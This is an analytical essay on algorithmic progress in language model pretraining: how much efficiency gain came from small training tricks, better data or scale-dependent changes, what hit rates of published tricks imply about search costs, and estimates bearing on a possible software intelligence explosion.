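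Repeated runs limit overfitting to a seed. In the first AlgoPerf competition, Distributed Shampoo and the baseline each reached the ResNet-50 target with at least one of the five seeds but failed with most of them. With a single run per entry, either might have counted as a success.

The organizers of that competition also tested entries on six variants of the tasks, for example with a different activation function, to discourage overfitting. They drew the variants only after entries had closed, and an entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the original task. Leaving the variants out of the scoring hardly changed the rankings, and removing any one task changed only one of the winners. This suggests that the results didn't depend much on the choice of tasks, though entrants might have overfitted more if they hadn't expected the variants.

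Differences in hardware and software are harder to eliminate. In the 2026 round, the winning version of Schedule-Free AdamW, written in PyTorch, missed the language-model target, while a version in JAX, another software framework, reached it in about a third of the time allowed. The JAX version came fifth overall. Autoresearch has a similar weakness because it fixes the training time at five minutes, and a slower machine completes fewer steps in that time. In an informal test on a laptop GPU, The New Guard ran 127 experiments and found that only changes that sped up the model helped.

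The speedrun's gains probably depend less on its particular machine. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI tools to estimate the number of arithmetic operations behind each record and found that it fell roughly in line with training time. If those estimates are right, most of the speedup came from needing less computation, which should carry over to other hardware, at least for models of the same size.

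## How much of past progress came from small tricks

The NanoGPT speedrun made one small model about 35 times as fast to train. For the whole field, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2014 and 2023 (later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023). Later experiments suggest that most of that gain came from better data and a few large changes whose benefit grows with compute, rather than from many small tricks.

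### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Nobody measured this gain directly. Ho and colleagues collected the results of 231 published language models on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, then fitted a loss curve of this form:

L = A / (N · q_N)^α + B / (D · q_D)^β

The factors q_N and q_D represent how efficiently the models of a given year use their parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and they grow by a fixed percentage each year. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fit attributes the difference to these factors.

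The preferred version of the fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months. At 7.8 months per halving, a 22,000-fold gain takes 14.4 halvings, or a little over nine years. Over the same period, halving times of 4.5 and 14.3 months would give total gains of about 34 million and 230. The abstract of the conference version, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the total gain would be only about 35. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000.

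Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training data. It has trouble separating algorithms from compute too, because both improved over the same years.

Another problem, described in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), is that laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. To see why this matters, suppose that data is the only limit on performance, and that loss falls by 4 percent a year when the amount of data stays constant. To match a year's progress, an older method would need 2.7 times as much data if β is 0.04 (e^(0.04/0.04)), but only 1.11 times as much if β is 0.37. Underestimating β therefore exaggerates progress.

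The estimate of β will be too low if laboratories with better algorithms tend to use less data, perhaps because they are already ahead, and too high if they tend to use more. Underestimating β makes progress look faster than it was. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second. He suspects that the published rate is too high, because β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. As a first pass, he suggests that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

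That correction is probably much too large. It applies to the yearly rate, so it would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3, less than the gains people have measured in experiments. The difference in β may also have a simpler cause. Ho and colleagues' fit usually leaves out the irreducible loss, which makes the fitted curve flatter. The AdamW curve from the first section has a data exponent of 0.28, but near 6 billion tokens a power law without the constants matches it with an exponent of 0.043. Ho and colleagues report that including the irreducible loss hardly changes their halving time. Whitfill's recommendation to run experiments that change only the algorithm is more convincing.

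### Removing tricks one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older alternative, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of the block instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positional encoding | 1.44 |
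| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

Apart from the optimizer, these gains multiply to 3.55. But when the team reverted all of those parts at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the resulting 2017-style Transformer. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. The team attributes these gaps to the parts of a modern design suiting one another, so that an old part does more harm there than it did in its original setting.

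The size of this effect depends on how one measures it. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55. The comparison with the LSTM adds little independent evidence, because the same tricks account for nearly all the shortfall in both predictions.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues added layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute the same attention) to a model with about 50 million parameters. The combined gain was 3.48 times, close to the 3.65 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains. But gains don't always multiply, so a list of published speedups is an unreliable guide to what they achieve together.

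### A gain that grows with compute

The tricks in the table seem to help about equally at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. The benefit of moving from LSTMs to Transformers seems to vary with size, so no single number describes it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, where the gain at C is f(C) if the old method with compute C reaches the same loss as the new method with compute C / f(C).

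They trained LSTMs and 2017-style Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the curves are

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
Transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the Transformer's compute gives

f(C) ≈ C^0.247 / 1,250

| LSTM's compute (operations) | Transformer's gain |
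|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 22 |
| 10^20 | 70 |
| 10^22 | 220 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute roughly triples the gain. The answer also depends on which model's compute you fix. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much. That is far more than 220, because the LSTM has to move a long way along its flatter curve. (The team's unrounded figure is about 1,300.)

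Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and others recommended using most additional compute for larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 3.7 at the 2023 budget, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula. This estimate assumes developers had been following the earlier advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they had.

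| Source of gain at the 2023 budget | Factor | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply (ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.72). Together, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that an earlier version of the study had a similar result, 91 percent at a larger budget.

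The factor of 2.6 matches 1.33 for the modern tricks times 2 for expert layers, and the team took the 2 from other papers. The tricks they tested therefore contribute only about 3.5 percent of the gain on a log scale. Using 2.7 instead of 1.33 would raise the tricks' share to only about 11 percent.

These percentages leave out some small tricks. The LSTM baseline used AdamW and a modern learning-rate schedule, so it included improvements made after 2012. The Transformer depends on residual connections and normalization, which are simple ideas, and the experiments don't show how much of its advantage would remain without them.

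### How far the curves can stretch

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and the largest Transformer had 29 million. At the study's 40 tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by a factor of roughly 65,000 in compute. For small models the total is far lower, at about 76. That total multiplies the measured 7.9 by published estimates of the gains from expert layers, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens).

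Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. When they held the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the curve's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though this also changed the losses predicted for models they had trained. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the log gain in nearly all these cases, so their share is more reliable than the total.

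The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the comparison. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rate in short runs and acknowledges that a thorough search at every size might have improved its scaling. The LSTM's gradients also reached back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128 in a sequence. Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 how much an LSTM can gain from tuning, so a weak baseline could explain some of the difference here too.

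Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is further from Ho and colleagues' total than it appears. Gundlach and colleagues report a remaining gap of 6.5 times, which they attribute to data, tokenizers, untested tricks or errors in the exponents. But their figure of 3,360 covers eleven years, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000 covers a little over nine. With a halving time of 8 months, eleven years would give about 93,000, and the gap would be about 28 times.

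If gains do depend on scale, a yearly rate of progress can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with expert layers whose compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year but whose design never changes. The models' efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A fit that assigns improvement to calendar years, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, could count the effect of this growth in compute as steady progress from new ideas.

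### Whether rankings change with size

Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes at two model sizes. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, which mainly saves memory when the model generates text. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
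| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

One study describes layer normalization and rotary encoding as independent of compute because both helped at each model size. However, the compute they saved shrank considerably when the model only doubled in size. The two attention methods did much less harm in the larger model, but by this measure they still didn't help training.

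The table is hard to rely on because it is inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline, so its gain should be at least 1 by the team's own definition. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. The two model sizes are also so close together that they provide only weak evidence of a trend.

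Tay and colleagues covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the advantages of gated units and the Evolved Transformer shrank as models grew, and that the relative performance of other designs also changed greatly. This table shows each design's loss minus that of the ordinary Transformer in the same size class, so a negative number means the design did better.

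| Design | Tiny | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of softmaxes | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Lightweight convolutions | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Performer (a cheaper form of attention) | +0.41 | +0.48 | +0.55 | not reported |
| Universal Transformer | +0.26 | +0.16 | +0.06 | not reported |

Lightweight convolutions nearly tied with the Transformer at the smallest size but fell far behind at the largest. The Universal Transformer's gap with the Transformer narrowed as size increased. In the large class it was only 0.06 behind, with less than half as many parameters and about 20 percent fewer operations, though it ran at less than half the speed. The mixture of softmaxes stayed ahead of the ordinary Transformer, but its XL version used about 75 percent more operations.

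A shrinking difference in loss doesn't always mean a shrinking speedup. Still, the ordinary Transformer scaled best of the ten designs, though others beat it at particular sizes. This result and the LSTM experiments are good evidence that a ranking at one size may not hold at another. They are weaker evidence about minor tricks, because most of the designs whose rankings changed replaced a large part of the network.

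### What tests on small models miss

Suppose a laboratory tests two tricks with 10^18 operations. The first gives a speedup of 1.3, which falls by 15 percent with every hundredfold increase in compute. The second slows training at first, with a speedup of 0.8, but that figure doubles with every hundredfold increase. The laboratory keeps the first and drops the second. At 10^22 operations, the first gives a speedup of 0.94 and the second 3.2, so both decisions were wrong for training at that scale.

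Adding a test at 10^17 operations would help with only one of these mistakes. The growing trick would improve by 41 percent between the two tests, which is easy to detect. The fading trick would lose about 8 percent, which is about the error to expect from single runs with a seed noise of 0.005 in the loss. Detecting a slow fade takes several seeds or a much wider range of sizes, which is also why researchers still disagree about whether Muon's gain shrinks in larger models.

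If a trick helps small models but not large ones, someone eventually finds this out by using it in a large model. A trick that fails in a small model usually isn't tested again, even if it would help a large one. The published record therefore probably contains too many tricks whose benefit shrinks as models get larger, and too few whose benefit grows.

How serious this is depends on how well researchers can predict results at larger scales. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the most valuable advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips,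 enough to reveal many effects that an academic group would miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent gains can support arguments for or against very fast software progress, depending on one's other assumptions.

### Better data as the main source

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, offer a different account of recent years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public training dataset, then trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included changes to the optimizer, normalization, activation and positional encoding. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a web crawl.

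Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different text aren't comparable. Over the six years, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x and better recipes gave 3.7x. The recipe gain covers nearly everything this literature calls a training trick and amounts to about 24 percent a year.

They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap heavily. Multiplying them predicts a total gain of about 44 times over six years, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the same period. Someone who already had the 2025 data would therefore gain only about 1.25 times from the newer recipe.

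These results don't directly contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who trained every model on the same dataset and so couldn't observe any benefit from better data. Patel and Han also start in 2019, after the move to Transformers. Their low figure for recipes fits the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for changes made since 2017.

However, the benchmarks may overstate the gains from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Qwen3, whose developers used large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts, but the benchmarks don't test that. Part of the gain from data therefore comes from training on text that better matches the skills being measured. One newer collection, the Pile, did worse than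 OpenWebText on Patel and Han's benchmarks, probably because much of it consists of scientific papers, code and legal documents.

The experiments were also small and may understate the value of recipes. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they argue that many architectural changes matter because such changes keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small runs can't show. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need far more text overall. Repeating part of the grid with 100 times the compute would show whether the recipes' share of the gain grows.

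## What failed tricks change in the story of overlooked wins

Small tricks may account for only a modest part of past progress, but the successful ones often look as if anyone could have found them much earlier. This has led to a story about overlooked wins. Its strongest version is that simple changes gave large gains, that researchers could have made those changes years or decades sooner, and that many more must therefore remain undiscovered. The story leaves out the tricks that failed. Including them raises the estimate of how much work it takes to find a good trick, but it doesn't show that few good ones are left.

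### Simple ideas that took decades

*“Obvious” Insights Take Time* makes a good case for the first two claims. It is a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its examples are smaller random starting weights, ReLU in place of the S-shaped sigmoid function, and longer steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way.

Some arithmetic shows how much the first two matter. Suppose every layer has 1,000 inputs, the first layer's inputs have a typical size of 1, and the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 1. Each first-layer output is a sum of 1,000 random terms, so its typical size is √1000, or about 32. If we ignore the activation function, each later layer multiplies the size by about 32 again. The numbers reach about 10^15 after ten layers, and after 26 they are too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.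 Dividing all the starting weights by 32 keeps the numbers near 1.

The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers of it shrink a gradient at least a millionfold unless large weights compensate. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the gradient for those inputs.

Researchers proposed neural networks in 1943 and first applied gradient-based training to networks with several layers in 1967. Yet according to the *If Anyone Builds It* page, scaled starting weights came six decades after the original proposal, and the step-size trick first appeared in 2012. (Momentum, which has a similar effect, is older.)

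### What the story's supporters conclude

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude on their site that people can't count on finding a simple solution when they need it, and so shouldn't count on a timely fix for the dangers of AI. They don't conclude that many easy gains remain.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in a debate with Christiano about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained very little new technology but still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He also inferred from the difference between chimpanzees and humans that a small change in design can bring a wide range of new abilities. These examples support the claim that small changes can have large effects, but not the claim that anyone overlooked those changes.

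John Wentworth comes closer to the third claim. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, he writes that there is "lots of fruit to be picked" from more efficient code and algorithms. Rewriting a biochemical simulation in a faster programming language, with a few adjustments, made it about 100 times faster. A widely used software library matched French and English words by searching 100,000 sentence pairs for each of 900 million word pairs, which took 90 trillion operations. Going through the sentences and counting only the word pairs that occurred in them took only 10 million operations. Wentworth offers these stories as a reason to take the idea seriously, but not to be highly confident in it.

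His examples are mostly ordinary software, where success is much easier to predict. A programmer can count the operations in advance and know that the second version will be faster, but someone has to train a language model to find out whether a new activation function will lower its loss.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that a fairly simple and far more powerful kind of learning algorithm has yet to be discovered, and he offers the human cortex as proof that one exists. He answers the objection that someone would already have found it by citing suitcase wheels, Bitcoin and a recently redesigned baseball bat, all of which could have come years earlier. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies with extreme profit potential.

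For language models, Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer with well-chosen hyperparameters, have given less than a tenfold gain. He thinks this history favors the view that researchers soon get close to the best results possible with the available data and hardware. Someone can therefore believe in an overlooked new kind of AI without believing in a large supply of overlooked training tricks.

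### The cost of finding a winner

Many people date the deep learning boom to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, a graduate student trained it on two consumer graphics cards in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500. At that price, it seems hard to explain why nobody did it sooner. But $1,500 was the cost of the equipment for an attempt that worked, and a fair estimate has to include the attempts that didn't:

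1. The examples in the story are tricks that worked, and the story judges how easy they were to find by the cost of trying them.
2. Before the trial, nobody could reliably tell these tricks from the ones that would fail.
3. Someone looking for a winner would therefore have had to try losers too. If a share h of tricks work, finding one takes 1/h trials on average.
4. If each trial costs c, the expected cost of a win is c/h, not c.
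5. In fair tests, h has been well below 1, even for published tricks.
6. The cost of the winning trial therefore understates the cost of a win by a factor of 1/h.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because some researchers may have better judgment than others and so a higher h. But inventors thought most of the tricks in these tests were worth publishing, and many of the tricks still failed. Shazeer couldn't explain why gated units helped even after his own experiments showed that they did.

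The comparisons of Transformer variants from 2021 and 2026 give a range of values for h. The last column of this table gives the smallest number of independent trials, n, for which the chance that all of them fail, (1 − h)^n, is at most 10 percent.

| Test | Passed | Trials per win | Trials for a 90 percent chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: lower loss than the baseline | 15 of 51 | 3.4 | 7 |
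| 2021: lower loss, no extra parameters, no slower training | 6 of 51 | 8.5 | 19 |
| 2026: accuracy more than two standard deviations above the baseline | 6 of 19 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 2026: significant after correction, and stable at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 19 | 43 |

The gap between 3.4 and 19 trials per win comes mainly from the stricter criterion, so it isn't evidence that newer tricks are worse. The figure of 19 is also very uncertain because it is based on a single success. Treating the 19 modifications as a random sample gives a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 750.

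A 3-billion-parameter run in the 2026 study took about three days on 16 accelerators, or 48 accelerator-days. If every trial used that much compute, each win would require about 160 accelerator-days at the higher rate and 910 at the lower.

Published tricks are also a selected group, because inventors usually drop ideas that fail in their own tests. If one idea in ten were published and none of the others worked, it would take an average of 34 ideas to get one win at the higher rate and 190 at the lower.

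The compute needed would not also rise tenfold, because inventors can screen ideas with short runs. Suppose a screening run uses a twentieth of the compute of a full test, and one idea in ten passes. Finding a candidate then takes half the compute of a full test, and fully testing it brings the total to 1.5 full tests. A win takes the compute of 1.5/h full tests, which is about 5 at the higher rate and 28 at the lower.

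A low hit rate can be practical when trials are very short. Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept 20 of 700 edits, but each experiment took five minutes, so the search averaged about three hours of training per kept edit.

### How much delay a search can explain

Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, describes a Catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers quite a few years earlier, and those results would have justified the expense. But to find the techniques, they would have had to run many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers. The search had to wait until trials were cheap enough to run with almost no funding.

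A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long such a wait might last. Suppose the price of compute halves every two years and research budgets stay the same. A search that costs k times as much as one trial then becomes affordable 2 · log₂(k) years after a single trial does. The wait is 3.5 years when k is 3.4, 8.5 years when k is 19, and 15 years when k is 190.

The time needed to search for tricks that work can therefore explain delays of several years, but a search would need about a billion trials to last six decades. The wait would be longer if researchers needed several tricks at once and saw no gain until they had them all. With three tricks, each with a hit rate of 1 in 19, the search would take about 6,900 trials on average, or about 25 years.

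In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern says researchers already had methods that would work but didn't believe that making them much larger would be worth the cost. He thinks even recurrent networks would probably have matched what Transformers later did, at greater expense. If so, the field lacked compute, data and confidence, and didn't need another trick. He doesn't think, though, that deep learning could have succeeded decades earlier.

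### Tricks that came too early

Some good tricks were useless when researchers first tried them. Gwern notes that researchers introduced residual networks in the 1980s, to no effect, and reinvented them in 2015. The sigmoid example suggests why a trick that preserves gradients across many layers helps little in a network with only two. Two sigmoid layers may shrink a gradient only about sixteenfold, which larger steps can offset, while twenty layers shrink it at least a trillionfold.

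A trick that is useless with the compute available at the time has not been overlooked, because someone who tested it fairly would have been right to move on. The Chinchilla correction is a more recent example. Byrnes suggests that it came only in 2022 because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

Early networks may have stayed shallow partly because nobody knew the tricks that make deep ones trainable. If so, there could still have been some years in which researchers had enough compute but missed the opportunity. Small experiments may also have misled them. Gwern points out that when compute and data are scarce, researchers can get better results by building their own knowledge of a task into a method. The more general methods, which would later scale best, then perform worse in comparison.

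The best evidence of a real oversight would be a simple trick that clearly beat the other methods of its time on the hardware then available. For each example in the story, the period of neglect should start when the trick could first have done this, not when someone could first have written it down.

### A low hit rate and a large stock

Correcting for survivorship raises the estimated effort of a search and shows that winners were hard to recognize beforehand, but it doesn't show that few winners remain. The number left is the number of untried ideas multiplied by the share that work, and a hit rate estimates only that share. A pool of 10,000 untried ideas would contain about 526 winners at a hit rate of 1 in 19, while a pool of 100 would contain about 29 at a hit rate of 15 in 51.

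A low hit rate also weakens the objection that someone would have found a good trick already. Even in a field with so much money, competent researchers can easily miss a good trick if they can't recognize it on sight and finding one takes dozens of trials. The failures therefore make past researchers look less careless and make it more plausible that today's researchers are missing something.

Hit rates would be better evidence of how many good ideas are left if someone measured the rates repeatedly with the same test. If researchers try the most promising ideas first and few good ones are left, the rate should fall over time. The looser rates in the table are nearly the same, at 29 percent in 2021 and 32 percent in 2026. But one study compared loss and the other accuracy, and neither tested a random sample of ideas, so this is only weak evidence that good ideas aren't running out.

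### Good tricks that fail fair tests

Fair tests reject some tricks that work, so the true hit rate is probably higher than the pass rate on the strictest test in the table. A trick that truly added 0.5 points of accuracy had only about a one-in-four chance of passing the corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters. If every good trick added that much, one pass would suggest about four good tricks among the 19. Counting hyper-connections, attention residuals and gated attention as good, because of their strong results at other laboratories, would also bring the total to four.

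Wrong rejections are evidence that more good tricks exist than the test identified. But anyone who searched with that test would still need 19 trials for each trick it identified, because a good trick that fails the test uses up a trial just as a bad one does.

More careful testing doesn't automatically reduce the compute needed to find a trick that works. With three seeds per trick instead of one, and ignoring noise in the baseline, the chance that a 0.5-point gain passes would rise from about 27 to 87 percent. Each test would also take three times as much compute, so the compute per trick found would hardly change. Running every trick once and spending more seeds only on the promising ones would take less.

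### Tricks that laboratories keep secret

Leading AI companies have good reason to withhold the tricks that work best. Byrnes quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that every such company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute, with gains that are often about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and very occasionally about 10x. Amodei guessed that this progress had reached about 4x a year. If many of these gains are secret, the public record understates how many tricks work, which is the opposite of the bias from publishing mainly successes.

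Byrnes doubts that the total is so high. He thinks Amodei's claim implies a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years, and suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60, they might record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, although the laboratory is using its chips no better than it did before the purchase. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and may be misreading Amodei.

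Amodei's figures cover only successes, so even if they were exactly right, the hit rate could still be low. About eight gains of 1.2x make a fourfold improvement. At 19 trials per win, a company would need around 144 trials a year to find them, which is not many for a large laboratory if the trials are small.

Laboratories keep failures secret as well as successes, so nobody outside them knows whether their full records would raise or lower the measured hit rate. A laboratory can't gain from rediscovering a trick it already uses in secret, so the most advanced laboratories may have fewer easy gains left than public research suggests.

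### A few large wins

A search for training tricks can be worth its cost even when most trials fail. Suppose each trial costs 1 percent as much as a large training run, and a successful trick speeds up that run by 1.3x, which saves 23 percent of its cost. The search would cost 3.4 percent of the run at 3.4 trials per win, and 19 percent at 19 trials per win. Both are less than the saving, and the laboratory can use the trick again in later runs.

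Very large gains make the hit rate even less informative. By Amodei's figures, one 10x gain is worth about as much as 13 compounded gains of 1.2x, so one such success could outweigh many failures.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the failures that looking for tricks is wasted effort, but it gives less support to the claim that big wins are cheap to find. If a gain appears only in large models, then c, the cost of a trial, is also high. Josephson considers this a crux in the debate over whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly through better algorithms alone. Large wins are also too few for us to estimate their hit rate, and nobody has counted how many ideas as ambitious as the Transformer failed.

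## Estimates of how many cheap gains remain

Forecasters of AI progress need to know how many gains further research would produce, especially if AI systems take over the research. New chips require factories that take years to build, but a better training algorithm runs on chips a company already has. If many software gains remain on existing hardware, AI systems could find some, use them to run more or better AI systems, and find the next ones sooner. But if each gain is much harder to find than the last, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

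In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. They count data, prompting and the tools built around a model as software, so training tricks are only one part of it.

### Returns to research

Their main parameter, usually written r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. A doubling of software means that the same hardware can do twice as much intellectual work. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling also doubles the research done per month. Each doubling then takes

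2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, and every doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.71 | Months |
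|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers. The doubling times then never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are, so the formula predicts infinite progress within that time. Real progress would slow before then, because r has to fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware.

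Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### The case that many gains remain

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on the historical record. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4 to allow for gains that the estimates leave out, such as new abilities. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and that growth would stop if hardware stayed fixed.

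They think AI systems doing research could partly compensate for a fixed supply of hardware. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computation each experiment needs, and a large AI workforce could choose ideas more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop hopeless runs early. They also see no reason for the limits to lie just above human ability. The first systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

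Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this feedback loop with experimental compute held constant. Its results depend heavily on r and on how much AI speeds up software progress when it first takes over the research.

### The case that compute limits discovery

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho among the studies indicating that software progress would slow if the research workforce stopped growing. AI could supply the extra workers, but they would still need compute to test their ideas.

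Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated how much this matters. On a logarithmic scale, they put yearly growth at 1.1 for training efficiency, 1.3 for OpenAI's spending on compute and 0.85 for its staff. They guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, which gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If compute stays fixed and only the AI workforce grows, the effective value is about 0.32, a third of the uncorrected estimate. The same correction puts all the other estimates below 1. This assumes that extra labor can partly replace experiments. If it can't, research can grow only as fast as compute.

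In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute past innovations had required. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the original papers' experiments. Nine needed almost none. Among the rest, the number of operations per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Compute per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on compute per innovation nearly doubled annually.

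But the growth in experiment size doesn't mean that large experiments are necessary, and Barnett himself concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight H100 processors. The most valuable ideas didn't need the most compute either. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a third of what the RMSNorm paper used.

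### The case that the record is too weak to extrapolate

Ho and Whitfill mainly conclude that nobody has good enough data to settle the question. Their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the data behind them are poor. For example, they measured research on language models by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out borrowed ideas such as residual connections, developed largely for computer vision. Including the slower-growing research outside the leading laboratories would probably raise r.

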